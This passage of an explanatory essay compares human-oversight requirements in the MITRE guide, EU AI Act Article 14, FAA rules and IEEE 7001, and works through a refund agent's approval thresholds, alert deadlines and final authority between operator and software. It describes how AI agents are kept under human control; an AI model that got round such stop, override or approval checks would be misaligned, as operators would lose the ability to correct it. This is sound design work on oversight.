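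The voluntary MITRE guide, by McDermott and colleagues, collects requirements from published research and sorts them into ten themes. Its observability and predictability themes closely match the principles of inspectability and predictability. Directability, which includes stopping the automation and taking manual control, covers much of repairability. No theme covers maintenance. Some requirements still need to be made testable, as in the telescope example. One is that the system's behavior match the operator's expectations "under all circumstances", which no finite test could confirm.

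Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses on the Act's list, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The list includes software that decides who receives public benefits, but not a shop's refund agent.

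| Text | Inspectability | Predictability | Repairability | Learning from overrides | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA rule 25.1302 | Yes, as the FAA interprets it | Yes | Intervening and managing errors | No | No |
| FAA standard, automation chapter of 2003 | Yes | Yes | Manual override | Not among its general requirements | Mostly in other chapters |
| IEEE 7001 | Yes | At higher levels | No | No | No |
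| MITRE guide | Yes | Yes | Stopping, redirecting, overriding | Not one of its themes | Not one of its themes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | Partly, through known limits | Overriding, reversing, stopping | No | Left to other articles |

None of these documents includes a requirement to learn from overrides, probably because regulators approve a particular design, and a system that keeps learning soon differs from the one they approved. Article 15 of the AI Act treats continued learning mainly as a risk, because biased output can return to the system as input. The omission makes sense for cockpits, but builders of AI agents that store their users' corrections have to write their own requirement.

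None of these texts sets a number like 34 out of 40, and a general law could hardly set one for products as different as benefits software and medical devices. Without one, a company might check that a stop button exists but never measure whether operators press it in time.

### When requirements conflict

McDermott and colleagues warn that the requirements in their guide may contradict one another, because they are not all meant for the same system. Even within one system, a measure that prevents one error can make another more likely. For example, the FAA notes that guards and interlocks keep pilots from shutting down an engine by accident, but too many would keep them from shutting it down quickly enough when it is on fire.

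A designer can settle many such conflicts by considering how much harm each error would do and whether anyone could undo it. Stopping the refund agent by mistake makes some customers wait a few minutes, so the stop button should work with one click. Releasing all held payments by mistake could lose the money for good, so the release button should require confirmation.

The same comparison helps to decide when the agent should ask for approval. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed refund is wrong, *q* the chance that the operator catches the mistake, *L* the amount, *r* the share of it the shop could recover later, and *c* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when:

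*p* × *q* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose 2% of proposed refunds are wrong, the operator catches 80% of these, and each question takes a dollar's worth of the operator's time. If the shop can't recover any money from wrong refunds, the agent should ask about refunds above $62.50. If the shop recovers 90% of the money on average by cancelling wrong transfers, the threshold rises to $625. Making payments easier to reverse therefore spares the operator many interruptions.

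The operator's attention also depends on the number of questions. If so many arrive that the operator catches only 40% of the mistakes, the first threshold doubles to $125. The shop has to measure *q* at the workload it plans to use, by planting wrong refunds among the requests.

This calculation suits frequent, moderate losses whose rates the shop can estimate. Nobody has a reliable *p* for rare frauds, so the shop can set a fixed limit for those instead, such as never letting the agent send money to a bank account that the customer changed that day.

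Under the MITRE guide, automation has to report departures from normal but interrupt people only when appropriate. These requirements can conflict. The deadline for an alert depends on how long the error stays reversible. If a suspicious transfer leaves after 60 minutes and the operator needs ten to check and cancel it, the alert can wait until the operator finishes the current request, as long as it arrives within 50 minutes. An instant transfer leaves no time to cancel, so the agent has to ask before it pays.

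It is harder to decide whether the operator or the software should have final authority. The guide requires that operators be able to exceed a system's normal limits when they judge it necessary, but it also advises designers to consider giving automation final authority over some time-critical decisions. If the software wrongly blocks a large refund, the customer gets the money a day late, whereas a refund paid to a fraudster may never be recovered. The software can therefore block large refunds until a second employee has reviewed them.

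This kind of solution doesn't work for an aircraft's hard limit on how sharply the pilot can pull up, because a wrong decision by either the pilot or the computer can be fatal.
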